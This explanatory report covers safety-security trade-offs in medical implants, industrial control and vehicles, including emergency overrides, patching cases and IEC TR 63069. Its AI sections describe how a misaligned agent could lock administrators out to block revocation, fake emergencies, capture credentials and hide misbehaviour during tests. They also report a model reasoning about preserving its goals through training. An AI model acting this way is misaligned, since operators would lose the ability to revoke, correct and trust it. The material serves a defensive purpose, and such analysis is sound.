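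A security check can work correctly and still take too long. Attackers can drain an implant's battery by sending it repeated requests. One defence powers the check with energy from the external reader, so the implant has to collect enough energy before it can respond. A larger energy store is more dependable but takes longer to fill, and *Towards Realistic Battery-DoS Protection of Implantable Medical Devices* warns that too long a charging delay would block legitimate access in an emergency.

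#### An external guard

A guard device, or proxy, is a separate device that helps control who can access an implant. *A Secure Proxy-based Access Control Scheme for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) considers a patient who falls ill while travelling. Any qualified medic should be able to access the implant, whether or not the patient knows them, and granting access should not depend on an internet connection.

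This protects against unqualified strangers, including those who are close by. However, if the guard is lost or has a flat battery, an implant that then refuses everyone locks out the emergency doctor. If the implant instead accepts everyone, an attacker can gain access just by stealing or jamming the guard. A guard that works offline also will not be updated when a hospital cancels a dismissed employee's credentials.

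#### Override with logging

Hospitals already use "break-glass" access for patient records. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual conditions: a clinician can override the normal controls in a true emergency but has to give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards. In the paper's proposed design, the clinician scans a code on the patient's card and selects a "Break Glass" option.

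Granting emergency access immediately and reviewing it later avoids delay and holds clinicians to account, since they could lose their jobs and licences. But it does not prevent misuse. Review may be an adequate remedy when somebody reads a record without good reason, but it comes too late if somebody switches off a defibrillator.

#### Designing access and security together

*Safety and security co-design with application to medical device industry* (Filippini and Simensen, 2025) suggests that access to the controls is of little use if the operator cannot trust what the screen shows. It analyses a proton-beam treatment for eye cancer. The patient looks at a small light while a radiotherapist in another room watches a live image. If the eye moves, the radiotherapist presses a button that stops the beam. The software checks time stamps to make sure the image is current.

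The designers dealt with safety first and added security later, mostly as firewalls and access control on the hospital's network. Filippini and Simensen found that an attacker who got past these could tamper with the system clocks to make an old image pass as current. The radiotherapist would still have the stop button but would see no reason to press it. An attacker who only wanted to prevent treatment could slow the server until the safety checks stopped the session.

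The paper recommends putting security measures inside the device as well, such as checking the network's time against internal clocks. It also recommends that manufacturers settle trade-offs during design and keep safety and security measures from interfering with each other. It does not test these recommendations on a redesigned system. But its case counts against any emergency override that trusts every command from inside the hospital network, because an attacker may already be there.

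### When the account holder is an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, often with its own accounts and passwords. CENELEC counts software processes as users, alongside people and devices, so an agent's account in a plant falls under the same rules. One requirement in the draft limits every user to the privileges they need for their work, but the matching test criterion mentions only human users. A manufacturer could pass that test with a component that gives an agent far more access than it needs.

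Locking out the reactor operator may remove the one person who can prevent an explosion, and locking out the doctor may harm the patient. An agent, by contrast, doesn't need emergency access for its own sake, so its operators can revoke its credentials on mere suspicion if something else can do its work.

People may depend on the agent's work, though. An agent that regulates a cooling system performs the control function, which is on the list of essential functions. The rule protects the cooling, not the agent's account, so operators can comply by preparing a simpler, trusted fallback that keeps the cooling running. Without one, they must choose between an untrusted controller and no controller. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* points out that isolating one system is not necessarily fail-safe for the larger system it belongs to.

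According to the same paper, changing the list of users or programs that a safety-critical system accepts can cause delay, because it counts as a software change and needs an impact assessment. To avoid starting that assessment while an agent is misbehaving, engineers can assess the system beforehand with each agent's account removed and record what has to take over from the agent.

Revocation can also be incomplete. Cancelling a password may leave an open session running, and an agent with broad privileges may have copied other keys or created new accounts. A device that checks credentials offline will keep accepting the agent until somebody updates it, like the guard device that has no record of the employee's dismissal. Operators therefore have to end the agent's sessions, replace every key it could have read, and look for accounts it created.

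### How an agent could use the operators' safeguards

An agent working against its operators could use account lockout to stop them from revoking its access. Without knowing any passwords, it could lock each administrator's account with five failed login attempts and repeat the attempts whenever the locks expired. The account used to revoke an agent's credentials should therefore not lock automatically, and the agent should have no network path to that account's login screen.

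Emergency overrides can create the opposite problem by letting the agent in. If certain sensor readings open emergency access, an agent that can alter those readings can fake an emergency, much as an attacker might to gain access to an implant. If the override requires a written reason, a language model can write a convincing one. Some of NIST's substitutes for lockout also lose their value if the agent runs on the operator's own workstation, because it then has the right network address and device.

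CENELEC's supervisor override lets a supervisor give an operator extra privileges for a limited time without closing the current session, which saves time when a process is behaving strangely. But if an AI assistant is working in that session, it may receive the same privileges, even though the supervisor meant to give them only to the operator.

### Which overrides can stay

Emergency overrides remain necessary when an agent is involved, because emergencies still occur. The table lists which overrides operators can keep and under what conditions.

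| Override | Keep it? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Local stop button or manual valve without a login | Yes | No software can operate or disable it, and it only moves the process towards its safe state |
| Control room console without lockout | Yes | The room has controlled entry, and the agent cannot use the console |
| Supervisor override | Yes | The supervisor uses a physical key or token, and the operator gets a new session that excludes the agent |
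| Break-glass access with a written reason | For reading information | Commands also require someone to be physically present |
| Emergency mode triggered by sensor readings | Only in some systems | The agent cannot influence the readings |

Physical presence is the strongest of these conditions, because software cannot turn a key by itself. It is weaker where the agent controls a robot or can persuade an employee to turn the key. It also delays the response at an unstaffed site, where the nearest person may be an hour away. Such a site needs an automatic safety function that works without the agent or anyone on site.

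Separate operator credentials help only if the agent cannot use them. If an operator types a password on a machine the agent can monitor, the agent can capture and reuse it. A hardware token that requires a touch for each use is safer, provided the operator can see which command the touch will approve.

Logging is the weakest condition on its own. The prospect of a review deters a clinician, but there is little reason to assume it deters a model. People can still use the log to find out what happened, as long as the agent has no account on the machine that stores it and cannot delete or alter entries. For commands that could cause harm within minutes, each use of the override should also alert someone immediately.

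Restoring an agent's access is less urgent than revoking it, so it can require more checks. CENELEC's draft includes dual approval, which requires two people to authorise an action with serious consequences, such as changing a critical setting. The draft notes that plants typically do not use dual approval for an emergency shutdown, where waiting for a second person could take too long. By the same reasoning, one operator should be able to revoke an agent's credentials, but restoring them should require two people. If an emergency override expires while the agent is still under suspicion, its access should stay revoked.

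## How can a certified system be patched, and does that carry over to an AI model?

Installing a security patch takes a system out of its certified configuration. Suppose assessors timed the blade machine's brake under version 3.1 of the controller, and the owner then installs version 3.2 to fix a security flaw. The blade probably stops as fast as before, but nobody has timed it with the new version.

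### Why both patching and waiting carry risk

Engineers patch a certified system through impact analysis and revalidation. They first trace what the change can affect, such as other code that calls the changed part or shares its memory or processor time. They then repeat the tests for everything affected. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* notes that the rigour of revalidation depends on how critical the system is, so the same ten-line patch needs far more retesting on a brake controller than on an office printer.

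Leaving the system alone also carries risk. According to the same paper, the likelihood of a security breach changes as flaws become public and patches become available. Once a flaw is published, attackers no longer have to find it themselves. A patch can also reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions. Filippini and Simensen call all security claims "impermanent" for this reason, and expect changes in a device's surroundings to trigger a new risk assessment even if the device hasn't changed.

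Whether it is better to patch now or test first can change, as an invented example shows. A plant has an untested patch with a 2% chance of causing a serious fault, and a week of testing would cut that to 0.5%. A successful attack and a serious fault would do equal harm.

| Situation | Risk if installed today | Risk if tested for a week first |
|---|---|---|
| Few people know the flaw (0.1% chance of attack a day) | 2% | 0.7% + 0.5% = 1.2% |
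| Attack instructions are public (1% a day) | 2% | 7% + 0.5% = 7.5% |
| Instructions are public, but the plant blocks nine attacks in ten | 2% | 0.7% + 0.5% = 1.2% |

Testing first is better as long as the chance of attack stays below about 0.2% a day. No plant knows these probabilities precisely, but the last row shows that a temporary block is useful because it gives the engineers a week to test the patch.

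### The Abbott pacemakers

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that attackers could reach certain St. Jude Medical heart implants through their home monitors. Abbott has since bought St. Jude. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes how someone nearby could bypass the pacemakers' authentication and send them commands, or drain the battery with repeated wake-up signals. The attack required high skill. Researchers had demonstrated it publicly, but no ready-made attack code was in circulation.

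The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new firmware, the software built into the device, in August 2017, a year after the report. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reprints the FDA's notice, which puts the number of affected US implants at 465,000 and gives the malfunction rates from the manufacturer's earlier firmware updates. The last column below applies those rates to all 465,000 devices.

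| Possible malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Cases if every patient had the update |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

The most common malfunction is fairly harmless, since it leaves the patient with the same unpatched pacemaker as before. The main harm comes from the 14 or so complete failures. On a crude count, installing the update everywhere was justified only if it would prevent more than 14 equally serious attacks over the devices' remaining lives, and none had been reported.

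The FDA asked doctors to discuss the update at each patient's next regular visit, rather than call patients in urgently, and to decide case by case. The update takes about three minutes, during which the pacemaker runs in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. For patients who depend on pacing, Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017) advised doctors to consider doing the update at a clinic that could provide temporary pacing and replace the device. These patients have the most to lose from a failed update, but also from an attack, which would happen without that care at hand.

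The forecast was fairly accurate. *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* (Qian, Channels and colleagues) cites a 2020 study by Saxon and colleagues in which nine of 220,500 updated pacemakers needed replacing. That is 0.004%, against the 0.003% expected for complete failure, though the nine were stuck in backup mode, which is a slightly different category. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports complications of any kind in 0.032% of about 406,000 updates to pacemakers and defibrillators. Most of these complications were discomfort from the backup pacing. Yet after two years only about a quarter of active devices had the new firmware. Saxon's group considered postponing the update justifiable because nobody had reported an attack.

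A case that Qian and colleagues treated complicates that view. Abbott had patched nearly all the home monitors remotely in 2017, but patients had to visit a clinic to have their defibrillators updated, and one 56-year-old woman had never had hers done. Her monitor connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The defibrillator's old firmware classified this as a possible attack and switched to backup mode, which treats any heart rate above 146 beats a minute as dangerous. Her own settings had put that threshold at 160, with a separate threshold of 214 for the most dangerous rhythm. She received painful shocks at home, probably because of a fast but non-lethal rhythm. The doctors could not confirm this because backup mode does not record the heart's signals.

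About 0.30% of some 83,000 defibrillators on home monitoring had switched to backup mode in this way, and none of them had the new firmware. (One of the paper's co-authors worked for Abbott.) That is about ten times the update's overall complication rate, although most of these resets may have been harmless. The woman's defibrillator was still in its approved configuration, but the equipment around it had changed, so the old evidence no longer described her situation. The new firmware responds to a suspected attack by switching off the radio until a doctor checks the device, and it leaves the heart settings unchanged.

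### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software for company computers. Its sensor, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of releasing updates. The company tested new sensor code extensively and released it in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", the files that define which suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for, went out quickly and without staging.

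On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the company released one of these files, and Windows machines began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to large organisations, so the disruption was much wider than that share suggests.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which specified 21 inputs for a certain kind of check, and the sensor's code, which supplied 20. Earlier content files had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning that any value would match, so the sensor never tried to read that input. The July file required a comparison with the 21st input, so the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. A program that checks new content had passed the file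 because it also assumed 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike had certified the sensor through a Microsoft testing programme, using the content files that existed at the time, so the tests could not cover a file the company wrote months later. The company correctly stresses that such content is configuration data and not code, but the data changed what the code did.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing the crashed machines manually. By 29 July, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

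An attacker who is already inside a network can do a lot of damage in an hour, so there is a case for fast content updates. But CrowdStrike's July file was a routine release to gather data on possible new attack techniques. It crashed machines almost as soon as they used it, so an hour's trial on a few hundred ordinary computers would very likely have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike's mistake was to skip that trial when an hour's delay would have mattered little. Abbott's much slower process produced accurate forecasts of harm, but it left three out of four devices unpatched after two years.

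### Working compromises

#### Separate the safety code

Engineers can keep the code for the safety function apart from the code that changes often. On the blade machine, this takes four steps:

1. Put the interlock program on its own processor, with its own memory and power supply.
2. Allow only a few defined messages from the networked part of the machine, such as a request to show the blade's status.
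3. Test that no message, however malformed or frequent, can delay the brake.
4. Patch the networked part as often as necessary, as long as the messages stay the same.

The third step is the hardest. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* notes that a separate safety argument for each component is valid only if the components do not interfere with each other. Filippini and Simensen say that attacks make the usual separation of critical from non-critical medical software harder to maintain, since an attacker can look for a path between the two that no accidental fault would follow. CrowdStrike had nominally separated code from content, but its kernel code still had to interpret the content.

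#### Compensate until the maintenance window

A plant that can stop for patching only twice a year needs other protection between stops, such as closing the network port that the flaw uses or disconnecting the vulnerable device. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* reports that when some Abbott defibrillators could not accept the 2018 update, their radio communication could be disabled instead. Disabling the radio closes the attacker's route, but the patient loses any monitoring that depended on it.

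The timing of the patch can also depend on the state of the process. Abbott's programming device will not update a defibrillator while the patient's heart is beating fast, because the defibrillator cannot give a life-saving shock during the update.

#### Stage the rollout and keep a way back

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing content to a small "canary" group first, then to successively larger groups. Engineers watch each group for a while before continuing, and roll the change back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to accept new content.

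A small first group reveals only common faults. The fault in the July file would have shown up in a group of ten. A fault that disables 3 devices in 100,000, like the worst one in the pacemaker forecast, has only a 3% chance of appearing among the first 1,000 devices. The first group would need about 100,000 patients to give a 95% chance of seeing that fault at least once.

Rollback needs testing too, because a machine that cannot start cannot download the old version. The old version may also contain the fault that the patch was meant to fix. Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* describes an update that addressed a dangerous fault and corrected two "unintended behaviors" linked to the previous update. Undoing the previous update instead would have restored whatever problems it had fixed.

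#### Agree on classes of change in advance

Assessors can approve a type of change once, together with the limits it must respect and the tests it must pass. The owner then needs no new approval for each example. The blade machine might have three classes:

| Change | Check before use | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a user account | Confirm that the stop button still works | No |
| Patch the networked part | Repeat the message tests and time the brake | No, unless a result changes |
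| Change the interlock program | Full impact analysis and revalidation | Yes |

A class of changes can be treated as safe only if its limits are set correctly. CrowdStrike in effect treated all new content as one safe class, based on a stress test in March and four successful releases, none of which had used the 21st field. It now tests every new file and checks that the file requires no more inputs than the sensor supplies.

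### What the law requires

Two United Nations regulations build similar compromises into vehicle approval. UN Regulation No. 155 covers cybersecurity. A manufacturer must run a management system for security risks, and the authorities audit it. INCIBE's *New 2024 cybersecurity regulations for vehicles* describes a risk assessment that includes every component in the supply chain. UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) lists what the manufacturer has to document for each one:

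- the purpose of the update and the vehicle functions it may affect;
- whether any of those functions have type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, and whether they still meet its requirements;
- how and under what conditions the update may run;
- confirmation that it is safe and secure and has passed verification and validation.

The manufacturer also has to assess whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. CrowdStrike's distinction between code and data would be hard to apply under these rules, because the regulation's definition of a software update, as Glama reproduces it, includes a change to configuration parameters.

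The two regulations apply from different dates, although INCIBE gives the same dates for both. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, which Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, revised in May 2026, the EU has applied the cybersecurity rules to new types of mass-produced cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. The update rules have applied to all new types since July 2024. Since 7 July 2026 they have also applied to every new complete vehicle whose manufacturer changes type-approved features by software after registration. For vehicles that a second company finishes, such as a van chassis that becomes an ambulance, the deadline is July 2029.

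The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most other products that connect to a device or network, including industrial controllers. It excludes medical devices and type-approved vehicles, which have their own rules. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates for at least five years, or for as long as the product is expected to be in use, if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, they must deliver security updates separately from new features, which makes impact analysis easier. They must also report any actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning about it. The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the others will apply from 11 December 2027.

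The act also has a pre-agreed class of changes. Under its recitals, a security update that only reduces risk, without changing the product's intended purpose, is not a substantial modification, so it does not trigger a new conformity assessment. But the act concerns cybersecurity, and a plant's safety assessor may still want the brake timed again. The recitals also exempt industrial settings from automatic updates where these could disrupt operations. Plant owners will therefore receive more patches and still have to decide when to install each one.

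### Retraining as a patch

The behaviour of an AI model depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Developers who find a dangerous behaviour can retrain the model, adjusting its weights until the behaviour disappears from their tests. This resembles a patch, but impact analysis works poorly on it because each weight contributes to many behaviours, and there is no list of the functions that depend on a particular weight. Some methods train only a small set of added weights, but even these can influence everything the model does. A developer asked which functions the update may affect, as under Regulation No. 156, could therefore not rule out any of them.

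After each retraining, earlier evaluations may therefore no longer be valid. A developer can repeat all the tests on the new version, which is much cheaper for software than for a pacemaker. But the tests cover only some situations, and a model that scores better on them may not behave better in others.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic report such a gap. They experimented on older versions of Claude, the company's model, which sometimes misbehaved in a test built around fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task from the test, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories of AIs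 behaving well, also helped.

The narrow patch appeared to work on the test that prompted it but failed elsewhere. The broader training worked better because it changed behaviour far from the training examples. That wide reach also makes its effects harder to bound, so the developer has to revalidate more of the model's behaviour to certify it.

This makes separation more valuable for AI models than for ordinary software. If a fixed, independent limit keeps a cooling system's temperature in range whatever the model requests, engineers can retrain the model without repeating the safety case for that limit. Compensating controls also carry over, so operators can remove the model's permission to change server logs today and spend a month retraining it. Pre-agreed classes work for changes to permissions but poorly for retraining, because nobody can state the limits that new weights will stay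 within.

### When a patch removes only the symptom

CrowdStrike first stopped the crashes by blocking any file that used the 21st field. It then corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. Engineers could read the code and see that this second repair dealt with the cause.

Developers cannot yet check a repair by reading a model's weights, so they judge it mostly by behaviour. Suppose a model switches off the logs in 40 of 1,000 test runs. The developers penalise this in training, and the new version does it in none of 1,000 runs. The model may have lost the tendency, or it may have learned to leave the logs alone when a run looks like a test, since training would reward both outcomes equally. Zero cases in 1,000 runs would suggest a true rate below about 0.3% if the model behaves the same in tests and in use, but the result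 is weak evidence about real use if the model can tell the difference. A staged rollout has the same weakness, because an adversarial model could behave well in the early stages and wait for the full release to misbehave.

A model might also influence what training does to it. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. In these cases it seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

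The reasoning was occasional and its apparent aim was benign, and the finding does not show that a model has kept a harmful goal through a repair. But it does undermine an assumption behind every ordinary patch, which is that the component plays no part in its own repair. A pacemaker cannot behave differently during an update to keep its old firmware. If a model complied with its trainers only to avoid further change, its behaviour in training would look like that of a model they had fixed.

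Developers can check a patch to a model by keeping some audits entirely separate from training, as in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues. If the score improves on the training cases but not on the audits, the patch has probably fixed only the symptom. Improvement on both is better evidence that the patch fixed the cause, but not proof, because a capable model might recognise the audits as tests too.

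### What rollback can restore

Rolling back a model is technically easy if the developer has kept the old weights. The saved copy is exact, so restoring it removes anything the latest training introduced, and the old evaluations apply again. Rolling back can also keep a service running while developers investigate.

However, those evaluations apply only under the old conditions. The woman's defibrillator had old firmware and a new monitor, and a restored model may have new tools, wider permissions or users who have learned how to get around its safeguards. Rollback also does not reverse what the model did in the meantime, so operators still have to deal with the effects, as they would after revoking an agent's access.

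Restoring the version from before the logging repair would bring back a model that switches off the logs in 4% of test runs. That version is unfit for work that depends on the logs, but it is worth keeping in isolation because researchers can study a fault more easily while it is still visible.

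## What does IEC TR 63069 tell engineers to do about the conflict?

A plant owner who patches a safety controller may have to satisfy both IEC 61508 on safety and IEC 62443 on security, which define some of the same words differently. IEC published its technical report TR 63069 in May 2019 to explain how to apply the two standards together in industrial automation. The committee first asked whether engineers should manage safety and security in cooperation, in one integrated system or separately. The report's central recommendation leans towards separation, with security engineers protecting an area and safety engineers doing their analysis inside it.

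### Guidance, not a requirement

An IEC technical report contains only recommendations, so a plant can comply with both standards and ignore TR 63069. In *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (2019), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the dependability of software-based systems and a critic of the report, counted only 27 pages of content, about half of them definitions. IEC's table of terms with multiple definitions has 12 entries, but Ladkin put the number at around 60, about half of them with clearly different meanings in the two standards.

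The first edition of TR 63069 is still current, and IEC's catalogue lists no revision. Its stability date is 2026, when the committee can confirm, amend, replace or withdraw the text. CENELEC adopted the report for Europe in 2020 and confirmed it in February 2026.

IEC has since published two related specifications. *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (IEC, 2020) covers both safety and security for industrial automation and control systems. TS 63074 (IEC, 2023) covers the control systems that keep machinery safe. It includes a security risk assessment and groups countermeasures under seven headings, from identification and authentication to resource availability. The European edition, *Safety of machinery* (CENELEC, 2024), excludes hardware tampering and foreseeable physical misuse. It would therefore cover an intruder who rewrites the blade machine's interlock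 program, but not a worker who tapes down the switch on the cover.

The current edition of IEC 61508 only partly addresses security. Ladkin (2019) analyses its wording in *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards*. Engineers must identify hazards from all reasonably foreseeable causes, including malevolent or unauthorised action. If they foresee such action, they "should" analyse the threats and specify security requirements. In IEC's vocabulary, "should" marks a recommendation, whereas a requirement would use "shall". The standard also does not explicitly require anyone to fulfil the security requirements once they are specified. This matters in Britain because the Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 as a benchmark when deciding whether to take enforcement action after an accident.

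Ladkin proposed making these steps binding in the next edition. A rival proposal would have removed malevolent action from the hazard analysis. That proposal seems to have failed, since the draft third edition still includes malevolent action in the analysis.

### The security environment

Inside what IEC calls the security environment, all relevant countermeasures "are in place and effective". These include countermeasures at the perimeter, between the units inside it, and at each unit, according to an IEC passage quoted in Ladkin (2019), *IEC TR 63069*. For the blade machine, they might be a firewall facing the factory network, a rule that only one workstation can send programs to the interlock, and a physical key that blocks program changes.

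The first guiding principle of TR 63069 builds on this definition. Countermeasures should protect safety functions against threats, and engineers who evaluate a safety function should assume that the countermeasures are effective. Two further principles concern the protection of security measures and the compatibility of the two sets of measures. Ladkin reduces the resulting procedure to four steps, some of them only implied in the text:

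1. Security engineers assess the threats and choose countermeasures.
2. Those countermeasures together make up the security environment.
3. Safety engineers analyse hazards and risks on the assumption that the environment works.
4. The project continues as usual from the results.

In the third step, the safety engineer times the brake and works out how often its parts fail, without considering whether someone has altered the program. This division of labour also helps with patching, because a new version of the firewall changes the security environment but not the safety analysis.

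BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from Britain's national standards body, questions whether this can work fully. It describes the idea as a static safety system behind a security shield that adapts to new threats. But security also restricts how engineers can design the safety system itself, so they cannot leave the static part unchanged.

#### Why the committee chose separation

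In *"Protected" Environments* (2018), Bertrand Ricque of the French aerospace and defence company Safran described two camps in the debate over TR 63069. One held that attacks are further causes of dangerous failure, belong in the hazard analysis and might raise the required safety integrity level. The other considered that far too expensive and complex. It came mainly from machinery and manufacturing, where the safety function often has its own hardware and software. The first camp replied that nobody could seriously treat a car, a plane or a whole plant as free from attack.

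*Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems*, a 2018 case study, illustrates the first camp's approach. Engineers applied a machinery safety standard and IEC 62443 to a real industrial system, then added sabotage and intentional misuse to the system definition and the hazard analysis.

Suppose an automatic vent on a reactor fails to open 1 in every 500 times it is needed. That meets safety integrity level 2, which allows up to 1 failure in 100 for a function that rarely has to act. If there is also a 1% chance that an intruder has disabled the vent by the time it is needed, the combined chance of failure is about 1.2%, which meets only level 1. An intruder who can also raise the pressure makes things worse, because the vent then fails exactly when the reactor needs it.

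But safety engineers who include the intruder in the hazard analysis still have no good way to estimate whether the right figure is 1% or 0.01%, as the supporters of separation rightly say. Still, security engineers can challenge a stated guess, whereas assuming that the protection works amounts to an unstated guess of zero.

Other standards bodies have adopted the idea. The OPC Foundation's *Security policy*, part of a specification for exchanging safety messages between machines, says that the final application needs "an appropriate security environment" and sets no security requirements of its own. The company that assembles the final system has to carry out the threat and risk analysis, so security goes unaddressed if that company assumes its suppliers have dealt with it.

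### Two assessments and one trade-off

TR 63069 keeps the safety and security risk assessments separate and makes both part of a higher-level risk assessment, where the trade-off analysis takes place. However, the two assessments measure risk in different units. IEC quotes one definition of risk for safety, the probability and severity of harm, and another for security, the expected loss from a particular threat exploiting a particular vulnerability.

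The safety team estimates that the lockout on the reactor operator's console will keep an operator out during a dangerous pressure rise once in 2,000 years, at a cost of 20 million euros, or an average of 10,000 euros a year. The security team estimates that a successful intruder would cost 200,000 euros. According to Control Global, security engineers treat an incident as inevitable, in effect giving it a likelihood of one. If the security team assumes one intrusion a year, the expected loss is 200,000 euros a year and the teams keep the lockout. If it assumes a 2% chance a year, the expected loss is 4,000 euros a year and they remove it. The teams therefore have to agree on how to express likelihood before they compare the two risks.

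Safety and security engineers also need to know how their measures affect each other. Matthew Squair (2019), replying to Ladkin on the mailing list, asked how security engineers could tell which countermeasures harm safety if safety engineers are free to ignore security. Encryption, for example, can make the checksum in a safety message less effective. The checksum reliably detects a few flipped bits, and engineers rely on this when they calculate how many errors will go undetected. With some kinds of encryption, however, one bit flipped in transit garbles a whole block of the decrypted message. A 16-bit checksum will accept about 1 in 65,000 such garbled messages, even if it would have caught every single-bit error in the unencrypted message. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) warns that securing a message in this way can invalidate the risk reduction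 behind its safety rating. A separate authentication code can catch the garbled message, but the safety assessor then has to include that code in the calculation.

#### Misuse and malice

TR 63069 assigns reasonably foreseeable misuse to safety, and the prevention of malevolent and unauthorised action to security. Foreseeable misuse arises from common human behaviour, such as taping down a switch to clean the blade faster. Rewriting of the interlock program by a dismissed employee is a security matter.

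The line is less clear for skilled attacks. Ladkin asks whether an owner of a few ordinary centrifuges should have foreseen malware like Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges and which many people attribute to a government. Many engineers would have said no before Stuxnet was discovered. After that, others could adapt its code, but an ordinary company still had little reason to expect a government to target it. Engineers can avoid some of this argument by starting from the outcome. A blade that turns with the cover open is a hazard whether the cause is tape or malware, so both teams should have it on their lists.

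#### When the two sides cannot agree

The trade-off analysis in IEC TR 63069 takes up less than a page, and neither side has to accept the result because the document is only guidance. In another post in the same discussion, Ladkin asked where any standard requires engineers to compare safety and security requirements and resolve the contradictions. He gave the example of an airport terminal, where vending machines are most available if the terminal never closes, but a security engineer may want it open only when guards are on duty.

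In practice the decision falls to the plant's owner, who bears the losses from both safety and security failures. The owner can name one person to settle disputes and write down which evidence would change the decision. Otherwise the team that signs off last may decide by default. TR 63069 does not replace the standing rule that Control Global's columnist recommends for unforeseen conflicts.

### Ladkin's criticism

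*IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (Ladkin, 2020) calls the technical report's notion of a security environment "overly-strong" and the accompanying threat assessment incomplete. A companion paper, *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (Thomas, 2020), describes the technical report as a misleading guide to cybersecurity in safety-critical systems.

The notion is too strong because it requires every relevant countermeasure to be effective, so that no vulnerability can affect safety, and no one can achieve that. Martyn Thomas (2019) accepts that everyone would want such an environment but objects that the definition does not help anyone build one or prove that they have one. Ladkin asked the mailing list for a single civil safety-related system that had such an environment, since standards should reflect what engineers can already do.

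The charge of incompleteness concerns how engineers decide which countermeasures are relevant. One of the document's authors explained that the security environment consists of all the countermeasures defined in the threat assessment. If the assessment overlooks a threat, the environment still counts as complete, even though the plant is exposed. Ladkin found no requirement to check that the assessment is complete. He prefers the definition from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, because it includes an explicit list of threats and the people or things behind them, which a safety engineer can check for omissions.

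*"Protected" Environments* (Ladkin, 2018) describes a control computer in one building and the equipment it controls, such as a turbine, in another, with cables and perhaps a repeater between them. Engineers who assume a secure environment will protect the messages against electrical noise but see no need for encryption. An employee with access to the link could then interfere with the messages.

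The procedure in TR 63069 does not require the safety engineers, who chose the message format, and the security engineers, who knew about the employee, to share what they know. A defender of the document could fairly reply that a competent threat assessment would have listed that employee. The text also provides for countermeasures inside the perimeter and allows defence in depth. However, these points do not address the lack of checking between the two groups.

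Bruce Hunter, a member of the working group, replied to critics in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (2019), stressing that he spoke only for himself. In an earlier exchange, *"Protected" Environments* (2018), he agreed that perfect protection does not exist, because attackers keep finding new vulnerabilities, and recommended defence in depth. This is sensible advice, but in giving it Hunter concedes much of Ladkin's case. If "effective" means several good but imperfect layers, safety engineers need to know what happens when all of them fail.

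### The Triton attack

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware known as Triton or Trisis. These controllers carry out the plant's emergency shutdown functions, so a security environment should protect them. Ladkin describes the targeted products as contemporary, so the owner could not blame old equipment.

The plant had two automatic emergency shutdowns, in June and August. In 2022 US prosecutors announced charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute. They alleged that the intruders wanted to disable the safety system, but that the malware caused a fault and the controllers shut the plant down. FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, found that a check between redundant processors had failed and triggered a safe shutdown. Designers include such checks to catch random faults, but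 this one exposed an attack. That was also lucky, because more careful intruders might have left the controllers apparently healthy but unable to act in an emergency.

The plant and its supplier treated the June shutdown as an equipment fault. The plant restarted while the intruders still had access, and investigators found the malware only after the second shutdown.

An engineer who assumes that the countermeasures are effective will look for a worn part or a software bug rather than an attack. In its guide, BSI warns that faults and attacks can produce the same symptoms, and advises engineers to investigate fault, failure and malicious action in parallel until they can rule some of them out. It also cautions against assuming that every failure is malicious, because many come from honest mistakes.

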